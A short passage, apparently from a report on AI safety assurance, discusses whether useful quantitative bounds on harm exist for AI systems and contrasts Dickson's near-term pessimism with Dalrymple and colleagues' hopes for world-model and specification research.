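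Whether a useful bound is known depends on the harm and on the state of research. A guarantee against large payments is useful to a bank, and a limit of 0.1% on wrong answers may be useful to a tax service. But none of the methods described here gives a low limit, justified by evidence available before release, on serious harm of any kind across everything a general-purpose assistant might do. Dickson expects this to remain true in the near term, while Dalrymple and colleagues think research on world models and specifications could change it.
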